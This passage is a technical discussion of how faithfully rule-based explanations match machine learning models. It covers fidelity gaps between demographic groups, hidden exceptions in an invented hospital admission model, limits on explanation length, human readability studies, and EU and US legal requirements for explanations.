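For the hospital, the maximum gap is 96 − 60 = 36 points. Fidelity for patients without asthma is 96.7%, so the mean gap is 36.7 points. Adding the exception for fever to the explanation raises overall fidelity to 99% but leaves fidelity for patients with asthma at 60%. The maximum gap grows to 39 points, even though the explanation got better for some patients and worse for none. Listing each group's fidelity avoids this confusion, and Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that maximising the fidelity of the worst-off group may sometimes be better than minimising the gap.

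The researchers used four data sets: the incomes of 48,842 people, the bar exam results of 20,427 law students, deaths among 21,139 intensive care patients, and reoffending among 6,150 defendants. On each they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. They explained every model in four ways. LIME and SHAP, which both assign a weight to each feature, gave local explanations. A generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, and a small decision tree, the closest of the four to a rule set, gave global ones. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for LIME's and the tree's explanations of the neural network.

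| Data (groups compared) | LIME, maximum | LIME, mean | Tree, maximum | Tree, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (2 sexes) | 6.9 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Bar exam (5 racial groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Intensive care (2 sexes) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending (2 racial groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

For logistic regression, the maximum gap never exceeded 3.7 points. SHAP showed no gaps when it used every feature, because its design guarantees a match with the model, but it did show gaps when it used fewer features.

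Balagopalan and colleagues summarise their results as fidelity gaps of up to 7% between groups and fidelity up to 21% below average. The 21% is LIME's result on the bar exam data. The 7% maximum holds only for some measures, since LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes on the income data. Zewe's MIT News report *In bias we trust?* (2022) describes the 7% as the gap between racial groups on the bar exam data, which matches the results for the global explanations but not for LIME.

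The income result also shows how the two measures can differ. With two groups, the maximum gap equals the mean gap multiplied by the share of cases in the group with better explanations. Here 6.9 is about a third of 20.6, so about two-thirds of the people were in the group with worse explanations. A group that large pulls the overall average down toward its own, which makes the maximum gap look small.

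Fidelity figures for small groups are noisy. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) notes that the variance of a group's average shrinks only in proportion to the group's size, so it favours confidence intervals and caution about sparse groups. If the rules agree with the model on 120 of 200 asthma patients, the 95% interval for fidelity runs from about 53% to 67%. A test on 1,000 patients would include about 20 with asthma, and agreement on 12 of them would give an interval from 39% to 78%.

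Uneven fidelity also distorts judgements about whether the model treats groups equally. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that when rules misstate the difference between two groups' decision rates, the size of the misstatement equals the difference between the groups' average errors, with errors in one direction counted as positive and errors in the other as negative. The hospital's model sends home all of the asthma patients and 47% of the others, a difference of 53 points. Under the rule, the figures are 60% and 50%, so an auditor who checked the rule for unequal treatment would find a difference of only 10 points.

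The researchers tried to close the gaps for LIME with Just Train Twice, which fits an explanation, gives extra weight to the cases it got wrong, and fits again. This narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three data sets but not on the reoffending data, and some gaps of one or two points remained. For the decision trees, they repeated cases from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This helped little on most data sets and substantially widened the gap for logistic regression on the intensive care data.

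Retraining the bar exam network to treat racial groups more alike cut the tree's mean gap from 7.4 points to 0.8. However, the gap was still 7 points on a measure based on how the tree ranked the students. Pushing the retraining further produced a network that predicted a pass for over 99% of students, and the rule "always pass" would explain that network almost perfectly for every group.

To estimate how these gaps could affect decisions, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who sees a model's prediction and an explanation of it. They held average fidelity at 85% and increased the fidelity gap from 0 to 15 points. As the gap grew, the officer's accuracy differed more between men and women. They estimate that among 60,000 applicants, over 200 would get a wrong decision because of the uneven explanations alone. The simulated officer's chances of deciding correctly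 came from earlier user studies of a different task. Because those chances depended on the quality of the explanation, the simulation came close to assuming that a larger gap would make accuracy more unequal. The researchers say that only studies with real users could confirm the result.

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) also found, independently and at the same time, that gaps are more likely when the model is complex and non-linear. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) looked for causes by simulating 20,000 people in two groups and explaining the models' predictions with LIME. The table gives the largest mean gap for each cause, all with neural networks.

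| Cause | Largest mean gap |
|---|---|
| One group is scarce in the training data | 1.6 points |
| The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 points |
| Training data miss part of one group's range | 4.5 points |
| A feature predicts different outcomes in each group | 27.6 points |

In these simulations, the amount of data about a small group had little effect on the quality of the explanations. The bottom row resembles the hospital's asthma problem, because being over 65 leads to admission for most patients but to discharge for those with asthma. Adding more asthma patients to the data would not improve an explanation that cannot include this exception.

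Mhasawade and colleagues also found that withholding the group attribute from the model reduced the gaps when the attribute was irrelevant to the outcome and increased them when it mattered. Both they and Balagopalan and colleagues tested LIME with a neural network on the same income data, but they found a mean gap between the sexes of about 7 or 8 points, while Balagopalan and colleagues found 20.6. Gaps depend heavily on the model and settings, so a developer can't rely on a figure from someone else's test.

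### Equal decisions, different reasons

When two features always agree in the data, fidelity can't show which one the model uses. Suppose every asthma patient in the hospital's records has an inhaler prescription and nobody else does. A model that sends home patients with asthma and a model that sends home patients with inhaler prescriptions then make the same decisions on all 10,000 records, so any rule about asthma has the same fidelity to both. The two models would make different decisions about an asthma patient without an inhaler prescription.

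Lakkaraju and Bastani exploited this on purpose. They built a bail model that used race and gender, then adapted MUSE so that its explanations excluded both and favoured features that users would expect, such as earlier time in jail. They prove that an explanation of this kind will pass a user's inspection whenever

a + 2b + c ≤ t, where:

- a is the disagreement between the model and its best unrestricted explanation;
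- b is the disagreement between the model and the best substitute model that does without the forbidden features;
- c is the fidelity lost if the explanation of that substitute must avoid them too;
- t is the most disagreement the user will accept.

If a is 2%, b is 1% and c is 0.5%, the total is 4.5%. A user who accepts 95% fidelity could then get an explanation that never mentions race, even though the model uses it. The quantity b is small when the other features together reveal race, which is common in data about people.

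**Changing one feature alone.** A tester who can run the model can separate features that always occur together. For example, she can delete the inhaler from a patient's record, leave the asthma in place and run the model again. The same test also reveals features that the rules omit. Assume again that 4,000 of the hospital's patients are 65 or over and that the model treats every possible patient as the table of its decisions suggests. If she reverses the asthma entry for each of them, at least 3,980 of the model's decisions change, but none of the rule's do. Ordinary fidelity reflects the omission only in the 80 patients who have asthma.

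The test can still miss features that affect the model's decisions. If the model sends home anyone with either asthma or an inhaler, removing just one of them from the record of a patient who has both changes nothing, and the tester might conclude that neither matters. She would also have to try removing both together. Some altered records will also describe patients who could not exist, as with a solver's counterexamples.

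Dai and colleagues use a version of this test for explanations that rank features. They add small random changes to every feature outside the explanation's top few and measure how far the model's predicted probability moves on average. A large movement means the explanation left out something important. Small changes suit measurements such as blood pressure, but a yes-or-no entry such as asthma has to be reversed.

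In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) applied the idea to language models that turn SHAP values into a written explanation for a rejected applicant. They generated each text with the applicant's protected attribute, such as sex, disclosed, withheld, or swapped for another value, with everything else unchanged. False statements were more common for some groups because of the other values in their records, so hiding the attribute did not solve the problem, but using a more faithful language model did. The attribute itself affected how much the text explained and how negative it sounded. A hospital that has a language model rewrite its rules for patients would therefore need to check the rewritten version too.

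**Comparing the features that matter.** Kozielski and colleagues divide the number of features that both the rules and the model use by the number that either uses. The hospital's rule uses age and blood pressure, while the model also uses fever and asthma, so the overlap is 2 / 4 = 0.5. They also use Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings, to compare how the rules and the model rank features by importance.

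The rules in their main experiment made much the same decisions as the models (kappa 0.82 to 0.83), but apparently for different reasons. The average overlap between the rules' features and the models' most important features was 0.18 to 0.25, and the correlation between feature rankings was at most 0.15. When the rule-building program considered features in the model's order of importance, overlap rose to between 0.68 and 0.76. Agreement on decisions fell slightly if the program used a separate ranking for each case, and clearly if it used one ranking for all cases.

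The low scores are a serious warning about fidelity, though the scoring was strict. It compared each rule with only as many of the model's top features as the rule contained, so a rule with one condition scored either 0 or 1. The improvement is also partly circular, since the program built the rules from the same rankings that the researchers used to score them.

Those rankings are also estimates. Bonasera and Carrizosa warn that importance scores can mislead when features are correlated, which is when an overseer needs them. According to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), SHAP values can understate the importance of a protected attribute on which the model still relies. If the two tests conflict, a change in the model's decision after someone alters one feature is stronger evidence than an importance score, because it comes directly from the model.

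### When the cases change

A fidelity score describes only the cases it was measured on. Even if the population doesn't change, a score measured on the cases used to fit the rules overstates how closely the rules match the model on new cases. The rules of Kozielski and colleagues had an average kappa of 0.99 or higher on the cases used to fit them and about 0.83 on new ones.

If only the mix of patients changes, overall fidelity is the average of the groups' fidelities, weighted by their new shares. Suppose the hospital opens a respiratory clinic and asthma patients rise from 2% to 10% of the total. If fidelity stays at 60% for them and 96.7% for everyone else, overall fidelity falls from 96% to 93%. But if all the asthma patients are now 65 or over, the rule is wrong about all of them and overall fidelity is 87%. The 93% estimate is then wrong because the 60% figure depended on the earlier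 mix of ages among asthma patients.

New kinds of cases are harder to allow for. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes, and fitted a linear formula to its predictions. The formula's R² fidelity was about 0.65 for that middle range and fell to 0.289 for the poorest tenth. It stayed at about 0.65 for the richest tenth, but the network's typical error grew by almost 80%, and the formula predicted prices better than the network did. An overseer who checked only fidelity would have seen no problem in the richest areas, so she needs to check the model's accuracy too. Rules may fail in different places than this linear formula did.

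A change can also affect one group alone. When Mhasawade and colleagues removed most of one group's range from the training data, the mean gap in fidelity rose from 0.18 to 4.46 points for a neural network that used the group attribute.

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) offers a simple way to present such results: fidelity on the original data, fidelity on the changed data, and the percentage drop between them. For the hospital with more older asthma patients, these would be 96%, 87% and about 9%. Measuring fidelity doesn't require correct answers, so the hospital can run the rule beside the model on every new patient and update the figure daily. To measure accuracy, it would have to wait to learn what happened to the patients.

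### What a fidelity report should contain

Balagopalan told MIT News that explaining these shortcomings to users is as important as improving the explanations. A useful report about the hospital's original rule would fit on half a page.

| Figure | Invented hospital |
|---|---|
| Test cases | 10,000 patients, including those with blank fields |
| Overall fidelity | 96% |
| Fidelity of always giving the model's more common decision | 52% |
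| Fidelity by the model's decision | 97.9% of discharges, 94.2% of admissions |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.92 |
| Fidelity for asthma | 60% of 200 patients (95% interval 53% to 67%) |
| Fidelity for asthma, 65 or over | 0% of 80 patients |
| Fidelity with no blood pressure reading | 0% of 20 patients (95% interval 0% to 16%) |
| Decisions that change if only asthma changes, 65 or over | model at least 99.5%, rule 0% |
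| Fidelity if older asthma patients become 10% of the total | 87% |

The report should also include the formula, the dates of the cases, the version of the model and confirmation that nobody used the test cases to fit the rules. If the records contain correct answers, the report should also give the rules' fidelity on the cases the model got wrong and the fidelity of rules fitted to the correct answers. A new version of the model needs a new report, even if the rules stay the same.

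The counts in each group matter as much as the percentages, because they let a reader weight the disagreements by the harm they could do. The board also needs to know which groups the developer checked. If the developer had compared only men with women, the table would have no rows about asthma. Only the test that changes asthma alone would suggest looking for them, and someone would have had to think of that test too.

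## Deciding how long the explanation should be

A developer can usually raise an explanation's fidelity by adding conditions, as "and no fever" did in the invented hospital example. But each condition takes time to read, so someone has to decide how many to include.

### What a shorter description must get wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that a sufficiently short explanation of a model must be wrong about at least one possible case. The proof measures length by Kolmogorov complexity. Write K(M) for the number of bits in the shortest computer program that gives the model's decision on every possible input, and K(R) for the same quantity for the rules. The complexity gap theorem is:

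if K(R) < K(M) − c, then R(x) ≠ M(x) for some input x,

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is short. Suppose the rules matched the model on every input. The shortest program for the rules would then also be a program for the model, so K(M) could not be larger than K(R), which contradicts the assumption.

K(M) measures how complicated the model's decisions are, not how many parameters it has. If a network with a billion weights has learned to admit everyone over 65 and nobody else, a one-line program makes the same decisions, and a one-line explanation can be perfect.

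The theorem does not determine how many inputs the rules get wrong. For example, a model might follow a short rule except for 1,000 possible patients, scattered at random among a billion. Its shortest program has to list those exceptions, which takes about 20,000 bits, so the rule alone is much shorter than the model. The rule is wrong for some inputs, as the theorem requires, but only for one possible patient in a million.

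It also doesn't establish whether those patients ever arrive. If all 1,000 have impossible records, such as a newborn with a pension, the rule's fidelity on real patients is 100%. This example disproves one of Rao's lemmas, which is that a shorter explanation must also have some error on average, even when some inputs never occur.

Rao's strongest claim about the number of errors is false as stated. It concerns random models, which decide each input by a coin toss. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and Rao claims that for nearly every random model, any explanation more than about n bits shorter than the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But with 20 features, the table has 1,048,576 entries, and replacing 1,000 of them with "no" makes the description almost 1,000 bits shorter while changing only about 500 answers, or 0.05%. The proof adds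 up a small probability for every short explanation, and there are far too many of them for the total to stay small. The argument does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. Even then, it has little bearing on trained models, which are useful because their decisions follow patterns.

Rao also warns that the length needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features. The theorem behind this warning gives a length that is always enough for a smoothly varying model, but a shorter explanation may be enough too. The paper's lower bound grows only in proportion to the number of features. Rao also shows that the exponent drops from 1,000 to 10 if data with 1,000 features lie close to a 10-dimensional surface.

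Rao concludes from these results that no regulatory framework can allow unrestricted AI capabilities while requiring explanations that are readable and have negligible error. This follows only if "negligible" means no error on any possible input. Rao claims in the proof that the error becomes non-negligible as the model gets more complex, but the bound used there does not grow with complexity. For a yes-or-no decision, the bound shows only that the rules get at least one input wrong. A regulator could require 99% fidelity on last year's patients without contradicting the theorem.

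Rao is still right to make the more modest claim that a regulator who sets both a maximum length and a maximum error may be demanding something impossible for a particular model. Rao recommends stating both limits and checking first whether any explanation can meet them. This check requires measuring fidelity at several lengths.

### Fidelity at each length

The ideal version of this measurement gives, for every length, the smallest error that any explanation of that length or less can have. The error never rises as the limit grows, because a longer limit still allows all the shorter explanations. Nobody can compute this curve exactly, but a developer can estimate one for rules:

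1. Choose a unit of length and keep to it. The total number of conditions is better than the number of rules, because one rule may have two conditions and another ten.
2. Start at zero, with the fidelity of always giving the model's more common decision.
3. Raise the limit in steps and fit a new rule set at each step.
4. Measure fidelity on cases that nobody used for fitting, and repeat with different random splits to see how much each point moves.
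5. Draw one line for all cases and another for each group of interest.

For the invented hospital, the curve would run through these points if the program found the best explanation at each length:

| Conditions | Explanation | Fidelity | Fidelity, asthma | Fidelity, no blood pressure reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Admit everyone | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | If under 65 with normal blood pressure, send home; otherwise admit | 96% | 60% | 0% |
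| 3 | Add "and no fever" to the rule | 99% | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | Also: if asthma, send home | 99.8% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | Also: if no blood pressure reading, send home | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People often read such a curve by looking for the elbow, after which extra length gains little. Here the elbow comes at two or three conditions, and an explanation that stopped there would leave out both exceptions in which the model sends home patients whom the overseers expect it to admit. Rare exceptions lie on the flat part of the curve because they barely affect overall fidelity. The asthma exception is hard to see in the overall line but clear in the line for asthma, which stays at 60% and then jumps to 100% at the fourth condition.

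Rao supports stopping early with a theorem that, beyond some length, each further bit reduces the error by no more than the previous bit did. This is trivially true, because once the explanation is as long as the model's own shortest description, the error is zero and cannot fall further. The theorem does not show that diminishing returns begin any earlier, at lengths people could read.

A measured curve can fall if longer rule sets start to fit chance patterns in the data. It also shows only what one program found, and a search like MUSE's can miss a better rule set of the same length. The curve's steepness also depends on the task. Going from one variable to 16 raised J-Miner's fidelity by three points on spam and 17 points on sarcasm.

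### When the shorter rules match better

The longer of two explanations can also be the less faithful. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (August 2026) gives an example, comparing its method, AXSGC, with an older one, LogicXGNN. On the Cora dataset, the model being explained assigns scientific papers to topics, using the words in each paper and in papers up to two citations away. Both methods produce rules from a decision tree at most 12 questions deep. The totals below are the number of rules multiplied by their average length.

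| Data | AXSGC rules | AXSGC conditions, total | AXSGC fidelity | LogicXGNN rules | LogicXGNN conditions, total | LogicXGNN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 6 | 15 | 100% | 4 | 7 | 100% |
| Cora | 77 | 620 | 90.7% | 318 | 2,990 | 78.6% |
| Citeseer | 72 | 680 | 83.5% | 445 | 4,290 | 76.6% |
| PubMed | 31 | 130 | 99.9% | 153 | 1,170 | 69.7% |

On the three real data sets, LogicXGNN used between five and nine times as many conditions as AXSGC and still matched the model less often. LogicXGNN builds its conditions from the shape of a paper's neighbourhood and thresholds on the model's internal numbers. AXSGC first finds an abductive explanation for each paper, here a minimal sufficient set of words, and its conditions refer to those words and their distance in citations. Extra length helps only if the conditions can express what the model responds to. In the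 hospital, pages of rules about age and blood pressure could still omit the asthma exception.

However, the comparison is biased in AXSGC's favor. To check one of its conditions on a new paper, someone has to run the model and work out which words were sufficient for its answer. The rules then "predict" the answer from words selected because they support it. Part of the higher fidelity may come from this leak. It also means an overseer could not use the rules to predict a decision before the model had made it. The experiments used a single random seed. The PubMed row deserves the least weight, because the model's own accuracy there was 99.9%, while models of this type usually score about 79% on that data set.

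620 conditions are too many to read in full, but a reader could start with the rules that apply most often. AXSGC's ten broadest rules cover 79.8% of the papers in Cora, compared with 34.6% for LogicXGNN's. An explanation made of AXSGC's ten rules could mark the other fifth of papers as not covered, which is safer than giving them a default answer. But it would need its own fidelity score, because coverage doesn't measure how often the rules match the model's predictions.

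### How many rules people can use

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how length and other kinds of complexity affect readers. They wrote rule sets about which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants did three tasks with each kind of rule set: they worked out what the system would recommend, checked a recommendation against the rules, and decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. The table gives the estimated extra time per correctly answered question.

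| Change | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line (2 to 10 lines tested) | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each line's answer (2 or 5 tested) | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept (1 to 5 tested) | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition (2 to 5 tested) | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Asking about a changed fact instead of asking for the recommendation | 21.0 seconds | 13.7 seconds |

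The last row comes from the experiment on length. Repetition had no statistically significant effect. The text reports that the number of lines and items had a significant effect only for meals, but the published p-values are smaller for medicines.

Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, slowed participants as much as five or six extra lines did. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time than when the rules gave it a name. A developer who shortens an explanation by defining a term such as "stable patient" may therefore make it slower to use.

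None of these changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think participants therefore responded to any difficulty by taking longer instead of making more mistakes. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiment on length, the odds of answering correctly were lower for questions about a changed fact than for questions about the recommendation, at about a quarter of the odds for medicines and a fifth for meals. A doctor who wonders whether the model would have admitted her patient without the asthma is asking this harder kind of question.

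Other accounts of this research differ on whether length affects accuracy. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports that, in an experiment with the same kind of alien rules, longer explanations made people less accurate as well as slower. The review may be describing *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the study, which also found that extra lines and new concepts slowed readers much more than repeated conditions did.

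The results probably overstate what an average reader can do. The analysis included only 367 of the 900 people recruited online, mainly because most of the others had failed the practice questions. The longest rule set had ten lines, so the study provides no evidence about a set of 77 rules. As in the MUSE study, the researchers marked answers against the explanation, not against a model.

Lage and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one, people found it harder to predict a house-price model's output when its explanation was longer. In another, people needed complete explanations to understand a recommendation system accurately. A study of clinical decision support found that very detailed explanations led to over-reliance, while short or missing ones reduced trust.

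For the hospital, the two missing exceptions would add two short lines. At the rates in the table, people would need two or three more seconds per question, which is worth it to learn about asthma and blank fields. Longer explanations may need better organisation more than cuts. In the MUSE study, people took half as long when the rules were arranged around the features in the question.

### What the law requires

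The main legal texts require explanations to be short and true, but none sets a minimum fidelity. They also protect different readers. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires that organisations using high-risk systems can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and that the provider's instructions are concise, complete, correct and clear. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing these systems can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it.

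Rao suggests that Article 13's demands may contradict each other when the model is complex. But a system can be transparent enough to use properly without a short rule set that matches it on every possible input. The harder practical problem is making an explanation both concise and complete. If a provider knows that its model sends elderly asthmatics home, omitting this to shorten the explanation would be hard to reconcile with the duty to give complete and correct information.

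These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as many medical devices.

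Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision (RGPD, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). It covers decisions that rely on an Annex III system, with some exceptions, and have legal or similarly significant effects, if the person considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 appears to apply already, because it is outside the postponed sections and, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 has not changed. However, the provisions that define which systems are high-risk are postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

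EU data protection law already gives people a related right. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the case of an Austrian customer. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data the company used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not concise and intelligible. The Court also rejected a detailed description of every step, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). It suggested telling the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

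A short counterfactual rule could provide this if someone has checked it against the model. The words "actually applied" rule out a simplification that gives a plausible but false reason. If the company considers the details a trade secret, it must give them to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

US credit law is more specific. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help her. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is hard to see. If a lender's model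 refuses everyone whose employment field is blank, for example, the notice to such an applicant must give the blank field as a reason. It would be wrong to give "insufficient income" instead, a short and plausible reason taken from a general rule about the model.

An explanation that gives four reasons may be enough for a refused applicant, but before anyone applies, a board approving the model also needs to know about the blank field. A developer should therefore choose the explanation's length separately for each reader.

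### Simplifying the explanation or the model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by using models that people can understand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases. If it is wrong about one case in ten, a reader cannot trust it on any particular case, or trust the model it explains.

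Rudin also argues that, when data have meaningful named features, readable models often predict about as well as complex ones. One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and earlier offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts.

Her argument about error has the same gap as Rao's theorem, because an explanation that is wrong somewhere may be wrong very rarely. But her practical point holds even if errors are rare, because an overseer who doesn't know which cases the explanation gets wrong can't rule out that the case under review is one of them.

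The evidence for her alternative is good for medical and financial records but weak for text and images. NeuroRule's extracted rules usually beat the network on unfamiliar patients, which is a reason to use the rules instead of the network. Nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does. Rule-based models can also be hard to read correctly because of the conflicts and redundant conditions that Siala and colleagues found.

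Two philosophers have defended inaccurate explanations by comparing them with idealised models in science. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it still helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher replies to the objection that explanations of an AI model from a separate, simpler system are mere rationalisations. He argues that the simpler system, like an idealised scientific model, can misrepresent what it describes and still give genuine understanding of it.

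Emily Sullivan responds to Rudin in *SIDEs* (2024). She argues that science has never required its models to be strictly true, so falsehood alone does not make an explanation bad. She proposes a framework for judging whether a particular distortion is part of a successful idealisation or deceives people, and finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations currently fail. Her defence of idealisation is therefore conditional, and does not show that any particular short rule set is acceptable.

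The comparison with science also has a weak point. Chemists know that the gas law fails at high pressure, and why. In the hospital, a program dropped asthma because too few patients had it. Nobody judged it unimportant, and the overseers don't know it is missing. A simplification can work like the gas law only if someone has found out where it fails and told its users.

Whether a simplification is acceptable also depends on its use. A manager planning beds could rely on the hospital's two-condition rule, which predicts 5,000 admissions when the model makes 5,200. The same rule is a bad simplification for a board deciding whether the model is safe, because the asthma patients it misdescribes are among those the board has to protect.

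Rudin's proposal would suit this hospital well. Five conditions reproduce every decision on record, so the hospital could use the rules instead of the model. A doctor who read "if asthma, send home" could then change the decisions by deleting that line, whereas deleting it from an explanation would only hide the problem. But the hospital can do this only after someone has found the asthma exception.

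## Finding the omitted exceptions and ranking them by harm

Different methods of searching for exceptions compare the rules with the model on different cases, so an exception that one method misses may be easy for another to find. Someone then has to decide which exceptions to include in the explanation, because there is seldom room for all of them.

### Grouping the known disagreements

Running the rule and the model on 10,000 patients gives the hypothetical hospital a list of 400 disagreements. That is too many charts to review one by one, so the next step is to find what these patients have in common. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) automate this step in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* with a method called DeltaXplainer. They designed it to compare a model before and after retraining, but a rule set can replace one of the two models.

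DeltaXplainer labels each case "agree" or "disagree", fits a decision tree to those labels and keeps the branches that predict "disagree". Each branch is a rule that describes a region of disagreement, listed with the number of cases it covers. The table shows how well this worked on electricity data, averaged over ten runs. The researchers created the small difference by adding random noise to some features of the later data, and the large one by shifting the features by a fixed amount.

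| Minimum cases per branch | Rules, small difference | Disagreements found | Rules, large difference | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case | 61.5 | 39% | 45.0 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 31.9 | 40% | 34.2 | 85% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 25% | 7.5 | 82% |
| 2.5% | 0.5 | 16% | 3.4 | 81% |

A high-fidelity explanation resembles the small difference, because it has few disagreements with the model. For that difference, the method found only two-fifths of the disagreements, even with no limit on branch size, and about three in five of the cases it flagged were false alarms. The false alarms matter less than the misses, because running the rules and the model on a flagged case immediately shows whether they disagree.

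Such a list could omit the hospital's asthma exception. If each branch must contain at least 1% of patients, or 100, the 80 older asthma patients are too few for their own branch. The tree could put all 200 asthma patients in one branch, but the rule and the model agree on 120 of them, so that branch would predict "agree".

It is safer to calculate the rate of disagreement for every group and start with the highest. For asthma patients the rate is 40%, compared with 3.3% for everyone else. The tester can check single features first and then combinations. The pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues used have 46 features, and a computer can quickly check all 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples. But with a 5% significance threshold, about 50 of the pairs would look unusual by chance, so the tester should confirm each suspicious group on new cases.

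A language model can also write the description. *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) gave a language model a sample of cases with the decisions of two simple models and asked it to explain where they differed. A second language model then used the explanation to try to predict each simple model's decisions from the other's. On one small data set, where the two simple models disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases, the second language model, given the best explanations, predicted 64% of the disagreements and 83% of the agreements correctly.

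Together those figures give an overall accuracy of about 79%. Copying the other model's decision without using the explanation would be about as accurate, because the models agreed on 75% to 80% of cases. But copying gets every disagreement wrong, so the 64% accuracy on disagreements shows that the explanation provides useful information. A description of exceptions therefore needs a separate score for the disagreements. VERBA also hasn't been tested on models that disagree as rarely as the hospital's rule and model, which differ on 4% of patients.

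### Looking at the narrowest rules

Rules that cover few cases tend to make many of the errors. According to the research summary *Small Disjuncts*, Holte, Acker and Porter (1989) first described this in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*. Weiss later measured it on 30 data sets in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*. In one of them, Vote, the narrowest rules had each correctly classified at most four training cases. These rules made 5.1% of the correct decisions in the test and 73% of the errors.

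Whenever the overall error rate was below 12%, the errors were heavily concentrated in the narrow rules. On a marketing data set where almost half of all decisions were wrong, they were spread nearly evenly over narrow and broad rules. Weiss counted errors against the correct answers rather than a model's decisions, so the parallel with rules that describe a model is imperfect. Still, the results suggest that the narrow rules are the place to look for omitted exceptions in a rule set with high fidelity.

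A short explanation may lack narrow rules because pruning has removed them. On the Vote data set, pruning eliminated 38 of the 45 narrowest rules, and the overall error rate fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. Broader rules then covered the cases those rules had handled, and became less reliable as a result. Averaged over the 30 data sets, the broadest rules, covering 10% of the training cases, were wrong 8.7% of the time without pruning and 11.6% with it.

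A developer should therefore keep the unpruned version, because the branches that pruning removed are possible exceptions. The developer can test each one by running the model on more cases that meet its conditions.

### Sampling for rare exceptions

The arithmetic is the same as for testing a single rule: a random sample of n cases misses an exception that affects a share p of cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the sample needs

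n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3 / p.

One odd case isn't enough to show a pattern, so the last column of the table gives the number of cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least five odd ones.

| Exception | Share of cases | Cases needed to see one | Cases needed to see five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, under 65, normal blood pressure | 3% | 99 | about 300 |
| Asthma, 65 or over | 0.8% | 373 | about 1,100 |
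| No blood pressure reading | 0.2% | 1,497 | about 4,600 |
| An exception that affects 1 case in 10,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 | about 92,000 |

In the hospital's 10,000 records, an exception as rare as the one in the last row would fail to appear 37% of the time.

A tester who can query the model doesn't have to wait for rare cases. She can take 100 real records, blank out one field in all of them, and run the rule and the model again. Doing this for each of 46 fields takes 4,600 runs. In the hospital, blanking the blood pressure of 100 patients aged 65 or over would turn nearly all of the model's admissions into discharges, while the rule would still admit everyone. Blanking fields two at a time takes 103,500 runs, which is still practical for most models. She can also set fields to rare values, such as a temperature above 41.5°C. These tests miss any exception that occurs only when three values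 are unusual at once.

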